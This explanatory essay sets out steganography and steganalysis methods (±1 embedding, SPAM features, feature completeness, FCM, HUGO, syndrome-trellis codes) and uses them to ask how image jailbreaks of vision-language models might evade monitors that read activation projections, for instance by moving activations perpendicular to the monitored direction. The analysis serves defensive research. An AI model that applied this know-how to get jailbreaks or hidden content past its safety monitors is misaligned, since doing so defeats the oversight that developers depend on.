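# What the steganalysis arms race teaches about activation-based jailbreak detectors

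## Hidden messages in images and monitors that read a model's activations

Steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary file, such as a photograph, so that an onlooker does not suspect it is there. Steganalysis means detecting such messages. Cryptography aims only to make a message unreadable without the key, so anyone who intercepts an encrypted email can still see that two people are exchanging secrets. Steganography fails if an onlooker discovers that a secret message exists, even if they cannot read it.

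Many steganalysts compute a set of numbers, called features, from each image and train a program to tell from them whether the image carries a hidden message. An opponent who knows which features the detector measures can try to hide the message while keeping those features looking normal. Steganographers and steganalysts competed in this way between roughly 2008 and 2012, and they published their algorithms and error rates.

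The same question now arises for AI models that accept images as well as text. People can use an image to get such a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. Some researchers try to detect these inputs by measuring a few quantities inside the model, but an attacker might learn to keep those quantities looking normal too. Lessons from steganalysis may help here, though they could also mislead, because someone attacking an AI model has a different goal from someone hiding a message.

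### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons set out the standard picture of steganography in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they write to each other. In the retelling by Böhme (2010), in *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis*, the warden will put them in solitary confinement if the letters contain an escape plan, or even scrambled text that might hide one. Encryption alone therefore doesn't help them, because their letters have to look innocent.

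Modern versions replace the letters with digital images and give the characters names. In the one that Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Digital Image Steganography and Steganalysis*, use, Alice writes to Bob and Wendy is the warden. Alice starts from a cover image X, which is an image with no hidden message. An embedding program takes the cover, the message M and a secret key K that she shares with Bob, and produces a stego image Y, which carries the message:

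Y = Emb(X, M, K)

Bob recovers the message by running an extraction program on the stego image with the same key, M = Ext(Y, K). He doesn't need the cover. Wendy must not see the cover, because she could compare it with the stego image and spot the changes.

Photographs make good covers partly because people send them all the time and their exact pixel values are unpredictable. Böhme's example of a bad cover is π written out to many digits. It is long enough to hold a message, but Wendy could check every digit.

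Researchers usually follow a convention from cryptography and assume that Wendy knows the full embedding program and lacks only the key. They also usually assume a passive warden, who inspects images but does not alter them. An active warden might distort every image in transit to try to destroy any hidden message. Luo and colleagues roughly estimate that more than 90% of current steganography research concerns a sender who modifies existing covers and a passive warden.

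### Changing pixels by one

An 8-bit greyscale image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 for black to 255 for white. The simplest way to hide a message is to overwrite the last binary digit of a pixel with one bit of the message. Even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers in 1, so a pixel of 100 stays at 100 or becomes 101, and a pixel of 101 stays at 101 or becomes 100. The change is invisible to the eye but can be detected statistically, because even values never go down and odd values never go up. Luo and colleagues note that some detectors can exploit this asymmetry when the embedding has altered as few as 5 pixels in 10,000.

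A simple change removes the asymmetry. When a pixel's last bit doesn't match the message, the program adds or subtracts one at random, so 100 becomes either 99 or 101. Bob still reads the same bit. This method, called ±1 embedding or LSB matching (LSB for "least significant bit"), is much harder to detect. Most later algorithms for images also change values by only one, and differ mainly in which pixels they choose.

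Steganographers call the length of the hidden message the payload and measure it in bits per pixel (bpp). A standard 512 by 512 test image has 262,144 pixels, so a payload of 0.4 bpp is about 105,000 bits, or 13 kilobytes, which is several pages of plain text. Simple ±1 embedding at 0.4 bpp changes only about 20% of the pixels, because about half the chosen pixels already have the right last bit. More efficient coding reduces this further, and Luo and colleagues show an image that carries 0.4 bpp with 7.65% of its pixels changed.

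A JPEG file stores each small block of the image as a set of frequency coefficients, and steganographers alter those coefficients instead of pixels. They therefore measure the payload in bits per nonzero AC coefficient (bpac). The AC coefficients are all those in a block except the one for its average brightness.

In either format, a longer message requires more changes, which makes it easier to detect. According to Luo and colleagues, the best current detectors err less than 10% of the time against most existing hiding methods above 0.4 bits per pixel on the usual test images. They consider those methods insecure at such payloads.

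### How a steganalyst trains a detector

±1 embedding can be detected even though its random changes of one look like noise and photographs are already full of noise. *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix* (Pevný, Bas and Fridrich, 2010) attributes this to the camera's processing. The noise in the raw sensor output is largely independent from one pixel to the next, but the camera then interpolates colours, removes some noise and applies filters, which makes neighbouring pixels dependent on each other. The embedding program adds fresh noise without this dependence. Each change is negligible, but a few tens of thousands of them measurably weaken the dependence between neighbours.

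To measure it, Pevný and colleagues subtract each pixel from its neighbour, which removes most of the picture and leaves mainly noise. They then record how often each small difference follows each pair of preceding differences, in several directions across the image, and average the results into 686 numbers. These numbers are the detector's feature space, meaning the set of numbers it computes from an input and bases its decision on. The detector classifies two images with the same 686 numbers the same way, however much they differ otherwise. The designers of HUGO, a 2010 steganographic algorithm, set out to exploit the kind of difference that such features miss.

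The training is ordinary machine learning. The steganalyst takes a set of covers, embeds a message in each, and computes the features of every cover and every stego image. Pevný and colleagues put half the images into a training set and half into a test set, and kept each cover in the same half as its stego version so that no test image had appeared in training in any form. They trained a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two groups of points, on the training set and counted its errors on the test set. Because Wendy knows the embedding program, she can make a stego image from every cover she has, which gives her an advantage over a defender who has to collect examples of attacks from other people.

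A trained detector gives each image a score and flags those above some threshold. It can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, when it flags a cover, and a miss, when it passes a stego image. The usual summary is the detection error P_E, the average of the two error rates at the best threshold:

P_E = min ½ (P_FA + P_MD)

P_FA is the false-alarm rate, P_MD is the miss rate (MD for "missed detection"), and the minimum runs over all thresholds. Suppose the steganalyst tests a detector on 1,000 covers and 1,000 stego images. At one threshold it flags 100 covers and misses 300 stego images, so P_FA is 0.10, P_MD is 0.30, and their average is 0.20. At a lower threshold it flags 180 covers and misses 180 stego images, for an average of 0.18. If no other threshold does better, P_E is 0.18. P_E is 0 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses or flags everything, so steganographers try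 to push it towards 0.5.

P_E weights false alarms and misses equally. Böhme points out that in surveillance, false alarms are generally considered worse than misses, and that no single measure of this kind is best for every purpose.

### What a vision-language model does with an image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its core is a language model, which works on vectors (lists of numbers). Software splits text into short pieces called tokens and looks up a vector for each. For images, a common design uses a separate network, the vision encoder, to divide the picture into small square patches and compute a vector for each. A small connecting network converts these to the same length as the token vectors. The language model then processes the image and text vectors as one sequence. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that appears in much of this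 research, one image takes up 576 positions in that sequence.

The sequence passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each layer updates each vector using that vector and the ones before it. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Researchers often look at the vector in the last position of the input, because it can contain information from the whole input and the model's answer starts from there. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, that vector has 4,096 entries at every layer. Changing an image's pixels changes these numbers, and anyone with a copy of the model can calculate how.

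A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Images give attackers more ways to do this. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) divides the attacks it tests into two groups. Some manipulate the prompt, for instance by moving part of a request from the text into the picture. Others use adversarial images, which contain small changes computed to alter the model's behaviour.

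Even a blank image can weaken a model's refusals. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that adding one to openly harmful text requests raised the jailbreak success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13% on one standard set of requests. The image had not been optimised in any way, and its presence alone shifted the model's activations.

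### Directions and projections

Because an activation vector is a list of 4,096 numbers, one can treat it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one. Wei and colleagues find theirs by averaging. They take harmful requests with images, separate those that the model refused from those that it answered, and compute the mean activation vector of each group at a given layer. The direction *d* points from one mean to the other:

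*d* = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖

They then run the model on an input with and without its image, subtract one activation vector from the other, and project the difference onto *d*, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The resulting number measures how far the image moved the activations along *d*.

The projection leaves out any movement perpendicular to the direction, as an example in two dimensions shows. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), a shift of (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A shift of (−4, 3) is more than twice as long, but its projection is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. A detector that reads only the projection cannot distinguish this shift from no shift. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the projection.

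The projection is still informative. On three open models, Wei and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks had larger projections than refused requests in the middle and deep layers, while harmless inputs stayed near zero. They computed the direction from one dataset, and the pattern held on others, including attacks with computed changes to the image. But those attacks were designed only to make the model comply, not to keep the projection small as well.

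Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) got a different result by choosing a different direction. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, they averaged the whole shift that an image causes in the activations, once for harmless images and once for jailbreak images. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two average shifts had a cosine of 0.949, where 1 would mean identical directions, but the jailbreak images caused a larger shift. A detector built on this direction would have to judge how far an image moves the activations, since harmless images move them in almost the same direction.

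This direction also has some influence on what the model does. When Yin and colleagues subtracted it from the activations on 63 jailbreak inputs set aside for testing, the refusal rate rose from 16% to 62%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left the rate at 16%.

Both teams use their directions to correct the model's behaviour. An activation monitor only classifies the input from the activations, often by comparing one or a few projections with a threshold. As in steganalysis, a program reduces each input to some numbers, and a person tries to get a forbidden input past it. It is less clear how far the resemblance goes, because a steganographer can put the message in features the detector does not measure, whereas a jailbreak has to change the model's answer, and the monitored numbers may be part of how it does so. The table lists the matching roles, but the comparison has yet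 to be tested.

| Role | Steganography | Image jailbreaks (proposed match, untested) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A steganographer who sends stego images | An attacker who submits an image to jailbreak the model |
| Detector | A classifier trained on cover and stego images | An activation monitor |
| Features | Statistics of the image, such as the 686 numbers of Pevný and colleagues | Projections of the model's activations onto one or a few directions |
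| What must be hidden | That the image carries a message | That the input is a jailbreak |

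## What it means for a detector's features to be complete

The 686 numbers that Pevný and colleagues compute leave out nearly everything in a photograph. The loss doesn't matter if the numbers preserve everything that distinguishes stego images from covers. Otherwise, a steganographer can hold all 686 at normal values and still leave traces that a different detector could find.

*On Completeness of Feature Spaces in Blind Steganalysis* (Kodovský and Fridrich, 2008) defines completeness and proposes a test for it. A feature space is complete if its features fully describe cover images, so that a steganographic method that preserves all of them is also undetectable with any others. "Blind" steganalysis means detection that isn't tailored to one embedding program. Researchers use blind detectors to catch hidden messages, to compare steganographic methods, and as an oracle when they design new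 methods, adjusting the program until the detector fails. The last two uses depend on completeness. If the features are incomplete, a method can score well on the benchmark even though a warden who measures something else can easily catch it.

### From matching features to matching images

Let P_c and P_s be the probability distributions of whole cover images and whole stego images. A function f computes an image's features, and P_f(c) and P_f(s) are the corresponding feature distributions.

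Suppose the steganographer matches the two feature distributions exactly, so that P_f(c) = P_f(s). The detector's decision depends only on the features, so it flags covers and stego images equally often. Its P_E is then 0.5 at every threshold, and no other classifier using the same features would do better.

Whether a detector can work outside that feature space depends on whether the distributions of whole images also match. If P_c = P_s, no detector can beat guessing. Kodovský and Fridrich consider this case, called perfect steganography, unlikely. If P_c and P_s differ, some set of images must turn up more often among stego images than among covers. A detector can then beat guessing with a single feature that equals 1 for images in that set and 0 for all others. So another feature space that separates covers from stego images always exists, and the original one was not complete.

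An example with only four possible images, A, B, C and D, shows how this can happen. Covers are equally likely to be any of the four. The embedding program produces A and C 40% of the time each, and B and D 10% each. A feature that records only whether the image is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D is useless for telling covers from stego images, because each pair makes up 50% of both. A feature that records whether the image is A or C is positive for 50% of covers and 80% of stego images. A detector that flags A and C therefore has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 and a miss rate of 0.2, for a P_E of 0.35.

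With real photographs, the steganalyst has to find the revealing set among an enormous number of images, and that set may have no simple description. So Kodovský and Fridrich say that the second feature space exists "at least in theory".

Taken literally, the definition is also very demanding. If two possible covers have the same features, a sender could send one more often in place of the other without changing the feature distribution. Only features that distinguish every possible cover can therefore be complete, and no short list of numbers does that. The same objection applies to a monitor that reads one direction in a model's activations, although an attacker may not be able to exploit the incompleteness. It is more useful for a steganalyst to ask whether someone can write an embedding program that matches the features, and whether someone else can then build a detector that catches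 it.

### Cachin's measure of security

The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed in 1998 to measure the security of a steganographic method by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between covers and stego images:

D(P_c ‖ P_s) = Σ P_c(x) ln [P_c(x) / P_s(x)]

The sum runs over all images x. For each image, the logarithm compares its probability as a cover with its probability as a stego image, and the formula averages this over covers. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a method perfectly secure if the divergence is zero, and ε-secure if it is at most ε.

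The divergence D limits how well any detector can perform, whatever features or classifier it uses. For example, a detector that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction e^(−D) of stego images, which is about 90% at 0.1 nats and 5% at 3 nats.

Computing features can lower the divergence but never raise it. The reason is that f sorts images into groups, with all the images in a group sharing the same feature values. The divergence between whole images then splits into two parts:

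D(P_c ‖ P_s) = D(P_f(c) ‖ P_f(s)) + average divergence within groups

The first part comes from differences in how often covers and stego images fall into each group. The second comes from differences between covers and stego images within the same group, averaged over the groups and weighted by how often covers fall into each. Both parts are divergences, so neither can be negative. The divergence between features therefore can't exceed the divergence between images, a result called the data processing inequality.

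In the four-image world, the divergence between whole images is 0.22 nats. The feature that pairs A with B has a divergence of zero, so all 0.22 nats lie within its groups. The feature that pairs A with C captures all 0.22 nats. If a detector keeps only the first feature, no later processing can recover that divergence, even with a larger classifier. The steganalyst has to go back to the image and measure something else.

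In these terms, a feature space is complete if a zero divergence between features guarantees a zero divergence within groups.

### An example with three features

Suppose a steganalyst could measure three independent features, each following a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 across covers. Embedding a message shifts the means by (2, 1, 1) and changes nothing else. The KL divergence between the feature distributions with and without a message is then half the squared length of the shift, or (4 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 3 nats.

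A detector that uses only the first feature has to separate a bell curve centred on 0 from one centred on 2. The best threshold is halfway between, at 1. About 16% of covers land above it and 16% of stego images below it, so P_E is 0.16. A detector that uses all three features can project them onto the direction of the shift, where the two centres are √6 (about 2.45) apart and P_E falls to 0.11.

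The steganographer now learns that the warden reads only the first feature and redesigns the embedding so that it no longer shifts that feature. Hiding the message still requires changing the image, and in this example those changes increase the shifts in the other two features to 1.5 each.

| Shift in the three features | KL divergence, all three (nats) | P_E, first feature only | P_E, all three |
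|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1), original embedding | 3 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| (0, 1.5, 1.5), first feature preserved | 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| (0, 2, 2), first feature preserved at a higher cost | 4 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The redesign reduces the one-feature detector to guessing, so anyone who tested the method only with that detector would call it undetectable. The detector that uses all three features still has a P_E of 0.14, only slightly worse than the earlier 0.11. The divergence fell from 3 nats to 2.25, so the steganographer gained some security, but far less than the one-feature test suggests.

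The table's last row shows that the redesign can also make detection easier. If the other two shifts each rise above √3 (about 1.73), the total divergence is larger than it was at the start. At 2 each, the three-feature detector's P_E drops to 0.08. The steganographer has evaded one detector but become easier for a better one to catch. This danger, known as overtraining, became a practical concern with HUGO.

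### Why an experiment can refute completeness but not prove it

The distributions of real features are unknown, so nobody can calculate the divergence between covers and stego images as in the example. Kodovský and Fridrich used experiments instead. To show that a feature space F is incomplete, a researcher needs one steganographic method that preserves the features in F and one other feature space F′ in which a detector catches that method.

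Proving completeness would require ruling out every such pair. If a steganalyst tries ten other sets of features and none works, an eleventh might. A different embedding method might also preserve F while leaving traces that one of those ten sets would reveal. Even a single failure is hard to interpret, because a classifier can fail from too little training data or because it is the wrong kind of classifier. A P_E of 0.5 shows that this classifier did no better than chance, but the two distributions may still differ.

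A useful test therefore needs an embedding method that preserves F as closely as possible. Ordinary embedding programs disturb the features, so a detector that uses F catches them directly. Steganographers had already written programs that set aside part of an image to repair its histogram, the count of how often each value occurs. Kodovský and Fridrich extended this idea to a detector's entire feature vector.

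### The Feature Correction Method

They chose a set of 274 features for JPEG images that Fridrich and Pevný had published in 2007. Of these, 193 describe the JPEG's frequency coefficients. They include histograms of the coefficient values, for the whole image and for individual frequencies, and measures of which values occur together in neighbouring blocks and how visible the edges between blocks are. The other 81, called Markov features, describe how differences between neighbouring coefficients follow one another, much as the later 686 features do for pixels.

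The Feature Correction Method (FCM) starts by splitting the image's coefficients, D, into a set D_e that will carry the message and a set D_c for repairs.

The program then embeds the message by changing some of the nonzero coefficients of D_e by one. FCM adds or subtracts one depending on which disturbs the feature vector less, whereas ordinary ±1 embedding chooses at random.

When a coefficient of 1 becomes 0, Bob can no longer tell that it was nonzero. FCM solves this problem with wet paper codes, which let Bob read the message without knowing which coefficients Alice was free to change.

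Finally, the program changes coefficients in D_c by one or two to bring the features closer to their original values. Suppose embedding turned a 3 into a 2. The histogram now has one 3 too few and one 2 too many, and changing a 2 to a 3 somewhere in D_c fixes both counts. That repair may disturb other features, such as the relations between neighbouring coefficients, so the program has to account for the whole feature vector. Because Bob doesn't read D_c, the repairs can't damage the message, even if they turn zeros into nonzero values or the reverse.

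To decide whether a change helps, FCM measures the distance between the original feature vector x and the current one y:

d(x, y) = Σ (x_i − y_i)² / var_i

The sum runs over all 274 features, and var_i is the variance of feature i across covers. Because of the division by variance, changing a feature adds less to the distance if that feature already differs a lot from one photograph to the next. If a feature has a variance of 100, moving it by 10 adds 1 to the distance, the same as moving a feature with a variance of 1 by 1.

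If the features were independent and Gaussian, and embedding shifted each by a fixed amount, this distance would be exactly twice the KL divergence, as in the three-feature example. But real features are not independent. For example, two histogram counts may nearly always rise and fall together across covers, so a classifier could easily detect a small change that moves them apart, even if that change adds little to d. A small distance therefore does not guarantee undetectability, even within the same feature space, and Kodovský and Fridrich still had to train a detector to check.

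Calculating the features takes time proportional to the number of coefficients, N, so recalculating them after every change would take time proportional to N². For an image with 262,144 coefficients, N² is about 69 billion. FCM instead updates only the features that a change affects. When a coefficient goes from d to d + 1, the program subtracts one from the count for d and adds one to the count for d + 1. The Markov features need more updates per change, but the total time stays proportional to N.

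### The test on 6,000 JPEGs

Kodovský and Fridrich tested FCM on 6,000 greyscale JPEGs, compressed once at quality 75, with a shorter side of 512 pixels. They trained a support vector machine on the 274 features from 3,500 of the images and tested it on the other 2,500.

Kodovský and Fridrich chose the split between D_e and D_c by trial, at a payload of 0.10 bpac. A larger repair set allows more corrections but leaves fewer coefficients for the message. If 90% of the coefficients were for repairs, and the nonzero ones were spread evenly, every nonzero coefficient in the remaining 10% would have to carry a full bit. With only 10% for repairs, each nonzero coefficient in the other 90% would carry about 0.11 bits. They used the 10% repair set when they compared FCM with two existing JPEG methods, nsF5 and MMx, at payloads from 0.05 to 0.20 bpac.

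They conclude that FCM is undetectable within the feature space it preserves. To test whether that feature space was complete, they needed a different one, which they made by changing one step of the detector, called calibration.

A detector that uses calibration decompresses the JPEG to pixels, cuts a few rows and columns off the edge, and compresses the result again with the same settings. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so if the detector cuts four rows and four columns, the new blocks straddle the old ones. The detector then compares the features of this reference image with those of the image it received. Steganalysts introduced the technique in 2002 to attack an embedding program called F5.

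The standard detector crops the image by 4 by 4 pixels. Kodovský and Fridrich changed the crop to 2 by 4 and left the rest of the design alone. The new detector still computed 274 features, but FCM had not been built to preserve their values under the new crop. Changing the crop made FCM detectable, which showed that the original 274 features were incomplete.

Catching FCM took only a small change, the 2 by 4 crop, without any new insight into photographs or a much larger set of features. The new crop only has to produce measurements that embedding disturbs and FCM does not repair. It does not have to give a better estimate of the original cover. Steganalysts had commonly explained calibration as a way to estimate the cover's features from the stego image, but *Calibration revisited* (Kodovský and Fridrich, 2009) disputes that this is its purpose and includes a case in which calibration makes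 detection worse.

FCM preserves the original features only approximately, so the experiment can't fully exclude the possibility that the new detector was merely more sensitive to the small disturbance left in them. But a difference outside those features is the simpler explanation. The original detector had direct access to them and used the same kind of classifier, and by the data processing inequality, no other detector could extract more information from them than they contain. For the disturbance to explain the result, the original classifier would have to have missed a usable difference in its own features.

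The steganalyst's obvious response is to enlarge the feature space, as Kodovský and Fridrich suggest whenever a test of this kind succeeds. Using both crops would give 548 features. A steganographer who knew this could try to preserve all 548, but would have to do so with the same coefficients, and restoring one feature would risk disturbing many more others.

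## Hiding by minimising distortion in the detector's feature space

The Feature Correction Method repairs the detector's features after embedding has disturbed them. HUGO, an algorithm for hiding messages in the pixels of greyscale images, is designed to limit the disturbance from the start. It calculates how much each possible change would disturb the features, then hides the message in a set of changes with a low total disturbance. Pevný, Filler and Bas (2010) introduced it in *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography*. Pevný and Bas had helped to design the 686 features that were then the main threat to such algorithms, so they knew exactly what the detector measured.

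### What the 686 features count

Steganalysts call these features SPAM, short for "subtractive pixel adjacency matrix", and each one is a probability. For example, if four neighbouring pixels have the values 100, 102, 101 and 101, subtracting each pixel from the one before it gives the differences −2, 1 and 0. One SPAM feature is the probability that a difference of 0 follows the pair −2, 1. If that pair occurs 1,000 times in an image and a 0 follows it 300 times, the feature is 0.3.

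The difference between two 8-bit pixels can take 511 values, from −255 to 255. *Steganalytische Untersuchung einer Erweiterung des steganographischen Algorithmus Hugo* (Kruse, 2013), a German thesis on HUGO and the attacks against it, explains that only the smallest differences occur often enough for reliable statistics. The SPAM detector therefore keeps only differences from −3 to 3. Three differences with seven possible values each form 7³ = 343 triples. SPAM computes the probabilities of these triples in eight directions, then averages the four horizontal and vertical directions into one set and the four diagonal directions into another, giving 2 × 343 = 686 features.

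These features worked well against LSB matching, which adds or subtracts one at random. Kruse reports that at a payload of 0.25 bpp, the SPAM detector had an error rate of 7.4%, compared with 20.6% and 37.6% for two earlier detectors on the same data.

### HUGO's distortion function

HUGO works with counts instead of probabilities. For each direction, it counts how often each triple of successive differences (d₁, d₂, d₃) occurs in the image. Steganalysts call these counts co-occurrences. The SPAM probabilities can be calculated from co-occurrences of pairs and triples, so an embedding program that preserves the co-occurrences also preserves those probabilities. Counts are also quicker to update after a change, because probabilities require many divisions.

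The distortion function compares the counts of the cover X with those of the stego image Y:

D(X, Y) = Σ w(d₁, d₂, d₃) × ( |ΔC₊| + |ΔC×| )

The sum runs over all triples whose differences lie between −T and T, where T is a limit that the designer chooses. ΔC₊ is the change in the number of times the triple occurs in the four horizontal and vertical directions together, and ΔC× is the same for the diagonals. Adding up absolute changes in this way gives what mathematicians call an L1 distance, here with a weight w on each term:

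w(d₁, d₂, d₃) = 1 / (√(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) + σ)^γ

With the default values σ = γ = 1, the weight is 1 when all three differences are zero and shrinks as they grow. Small differences are common, so a detector can estimate their frequencies accurately, which makes disturbing them risky. Large differences occur at edges and in rough textures, where a detector has fewer examples to learn from.

In a smooth patch of four pixels, all with the value 100, the differences between neighbours are (0, 0, 0). Raising the third pixel to 101 changes them to (0, −1, 1). The image loses one triple with weight 1 and gains one with weight 0.41, so the distortion is 1.41. In a rough patch with the values 100, 120, 110 and 130, the differences are (−20, 10, −20). Raising the third pixel by one changes them to (−20, 9, −19), and the distortion is only about 0.07. The same change of one grey level causes more than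 20 times as much distortion in the smooth patch, so HUGO puts most of its changes in textures and along edges.

In a full image, a pixel belongs to four such runs of four pixels in each of the eight directions. Changing a pixel can therefore affect 32 triples, and the distortion assigned to that pixel combines the effects on all of them.

### Why the hider can afford ten million features

With T = 3, HUGO would have protected only the triples that SPAM measures. Its designers worried that fitting one detector so closely would leave it vulnerable to others, so they set T to 90. Each difference can then take 181 values, which gives 2 × 181³ counts, or about 11.9 million.

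A detector of that period could not have used so many features. It learns from example images how covers and stego images differ, and the number of examples it needs grows very quickly with the number of features. Also, a 512 by 512 image contains about 2.1 million triples over all eight directions, so at least four-fifths of the 11.9 million counts must be zero. A count that is zero in nearly every training image is of little use to a classifier.

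The steganographer doesn't have this problem because she doesn't have to learn anything. She can count the triples in her cover exactly, and only needs to know how a change would alter those counts. Each change affects 32 triples, so the program has to update at most 64 counts, no matter how many millions the model contains.

This advantage holds against a detector that tries to use all the features at once, but a steganalyst who suspects a weakness in one part of the model can train on just a few features from that part.

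### Turning costs into changes

Neighbouring changes interact. If two adjacent pixels both go up by one, the difference between them stays the same, even though either change alone would have altered it. The distortion from a set of changes is therefore not the sum of their separate distortions. HUGO initially leaves out this interaction. It sets the cost ρ of changing a pixel to the distortion that changing only that pixel would cause, and adds up the costs.

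For additive costs, an earlier theorem gives the best strategy. The program should change pixel k with probability

p_k = e^(−λρ_k) / (1 + e^(−λρ_k))

where λ is the same for every pixel and depends on the length of the message. A pixel that costs nothing changes half the time. That is also when it carries the most information, a full bit. If λ is 1, a pixel with a cost of 1 changes 27% of the time and carries 0.84 bits on average, while a pixel with a cost of 5 changes 0.7% of the time and carries 0.06 bits. An image made up of equal numbers of the two would hold about 0.45 bpp, nearly all of it in the cheap pixels. For a longer message, the program lowers λ, which spreads more of the changes to expensive pixels.

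The theorem also lets researchers test a distortion function without writing a program that embeds real messages. They change each pixel at random with its probability p_k and check whether a detector flags the image. The result shows how secure the distortion function would be with the best possible coding.

Ignoring the interactions altogether leaves HUGO with considerable weaknesses, according to Kruse, so its designers added a step called model correction. After HUGO determines which pixels need a different last bit, it can still choose between adding and subtracting one, since either flips the bit. It processes these pixels in order of the distortion initially calculated for each, from highest to lowest. At each pixel, it recalculates the distortion from both options, given the changes already made, and chooses the option with less. A later change can therefore undo some of the distortion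 that earlier ones caused.

Tomáš Filler, who co-designed HUGO, describes a more general way to handle interactions in his doctoral dissertation, *Imperfect Stegosystems* (2011). He borrows a method from statistical physics and divides the pixels into interleaved grids, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, so that pixels on the same grid do not affect each other's costs. The program embeds part of the message in one grid, recalculates the costs, and moves on to the next.

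### Syndrome-trellis codes

Bob has the stego image but not the cover, so he can't calculate how much distortion each change would cause or tell which pixels Alice changed. Alice needs a way to choose the changes that cause the least distortion while still letting him read the message. The basic idea, matrix embedding, dates from 1998.

In a small version, Alice sends three bits using the last bits of seven pixels. Bob adds up the last bits of pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7. The first message bit is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. He gets the second message bit in the same way from pixels 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third from pixels 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each pixel belongs to a different combination of these groups, so Alice can produce any three-bit message by flipping at most one last bit. In one case out of eight, the pixels already give the right message. She therefore makes 0.875 changes on average,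 whereas writing three bits directly into three pixels would take 1.5.

Alice can also choose among changes that give Bob the same message. If all seven last bits are 0 and she wants to send 100, she can flip the last bit of pixel 1, which belongs only to the first group. Or she can flip the last bits of pixels 2 and 3. Both are in the second group, so their effects on it cancel, and only the first sum becomes odd. Pixels 4 and 5 would work as well. If changing pixel 1, in clear sky, adds 10 to the distortion, while changing pixels 2 and 3, in foliage, adds 2 each, the two changes distort the image less than the one.

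Alice can compare all the options for three bits, but a photograph with hundreds of thousands of pixels has far too many. Syndrome-trellis codes, which Filler describes in the same dissertation, make the search manageable by letting each pixel affect only a few neighbouring message bits, for example ten. A program then goes through the pixels in order. After each pixel, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of unfinished message bits are possible, and for each combination the program keeps only the set of changes that produces it with the least distortion. This procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the solution with the least distortion that the code allows, in time proportional to the number of pixels.

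Syndrome-trellis codes come close to the theoretical minimum distortion for a wide range of cost functions. Earlier coding methods worked only for particular kinds of distortion, and designers had to solve the coding problem again for each new algorithm. Filler offers the codes as a ready-made tool, so that steganographers can concentrate on designing the cost function. This also made it much easier to target a detector, because anyone who knew its features could write a cost function that penalised disturbing them and use the codes to embed the message.

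### Seven times the message

In tests on BOWS2, a standard collection of 512 by 512 greyscale images, Pevný, Filler and Bas found that HUGO could hide a message seven times as long as LSB matching could at the same level of security. According to Kruse, this figure is based on a HUGO payload of 0.3 bits per pixel (bpp), at which none of the detectors tested got its error rate below 40%. LSB matching stays that well hidden only up to about 0.043 bpp, which is 1.4 kilobytes per image compared with HUGO's 9.8.

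Absolute payloads like these depend on the size of the image. Filler proves that for a broad class of imperfectly secure hiding methods, the payload that can be hidden at a fixed risk of detection grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. An image with four times as many pixels can carry twice the message at the same risk, or half as many bits per pixel. The proof assumes that embedding changes each pixel independently, which is not quite true of HUGO. If the law holds approximately for both methods, HUGO's safe payload on a 12-megapixel photograph would be nearer 0.04 bpp than 0.3, but still about seven times that of LSB matching.

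A more serious reservation is that the detectors were the ones available in 2010, and HUGO's model contained all the statistics that SPAM uses. The sevenfold gain shows that optimising against known features can succeed against them. It leaves open how HUGO would fare against a detector designed with HUGO in mind, a question the organisers of the BOSS contest put to other researchers the same year.

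### The kink at 90

An algorithm overtrained to a model fits one feature space so closely that its changes become visible in another. Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub (2011) examined two cases in *On Dangers of Overtraining Steganography to Incomplete Cover Model*. In each, they looked for features just outside the hider's model and tested whether adding or substituting them helped a detector.

HUGO was one of the two. Its designers had raised T from 3 to 90 to avoid overtraining, but the model still had a cutoff at 90. Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub found that embedding left a kink there in the histogram of pixel differences, which covers don't show.

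HUGO's distortion function may explain how such a kink arises. When a difference of 90 drops to 89, one count in the model falls and another rises, and both changes add to the distortion. When it increases to 91, the triple leaves the model, so only one count changes and the added distortion is about half as large. For a difference that is already 91, an increase to 92 adds no distortion, whereas a decrease to 90 does, because it raises a count. On both sides of the limit, pushing differences outwards therefore adds less distortion than pulling them inwards. Weights are also low for differences this large, so HUGO makes many of its changes there.

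Four histogram features were enough to exploit the kink. At 0.4 bpp, a detector with 338 other features had a P_E of 0.196 against HUGO. Adding the four lowered it to 0.128. In a test on 1,000 covers and 1,000 stego images, that would reduce the number of mistakes by about a third, from 392 to 256.

Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub then raised HUGO's limit from 90 to 255 and repeated the test, and the four features stopped helping. Pixel differences can't exceed 255, so this version of the model has no edge for differences to cross. This makes it very likely that the limit caused the kink, and that the features had been detecting the kink rather than some general trace of embedding.

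HUGO seems to have kept much of its advantage. Even with the four extra features, the detector's error rate against HUGO was 12.8% at 0.4 bpp, higher than SPAM's 7.4% against LSB matching at the much smaller payload of 0.25 bpp. These numbers come from different experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

### An algorithm tuned to 548 features

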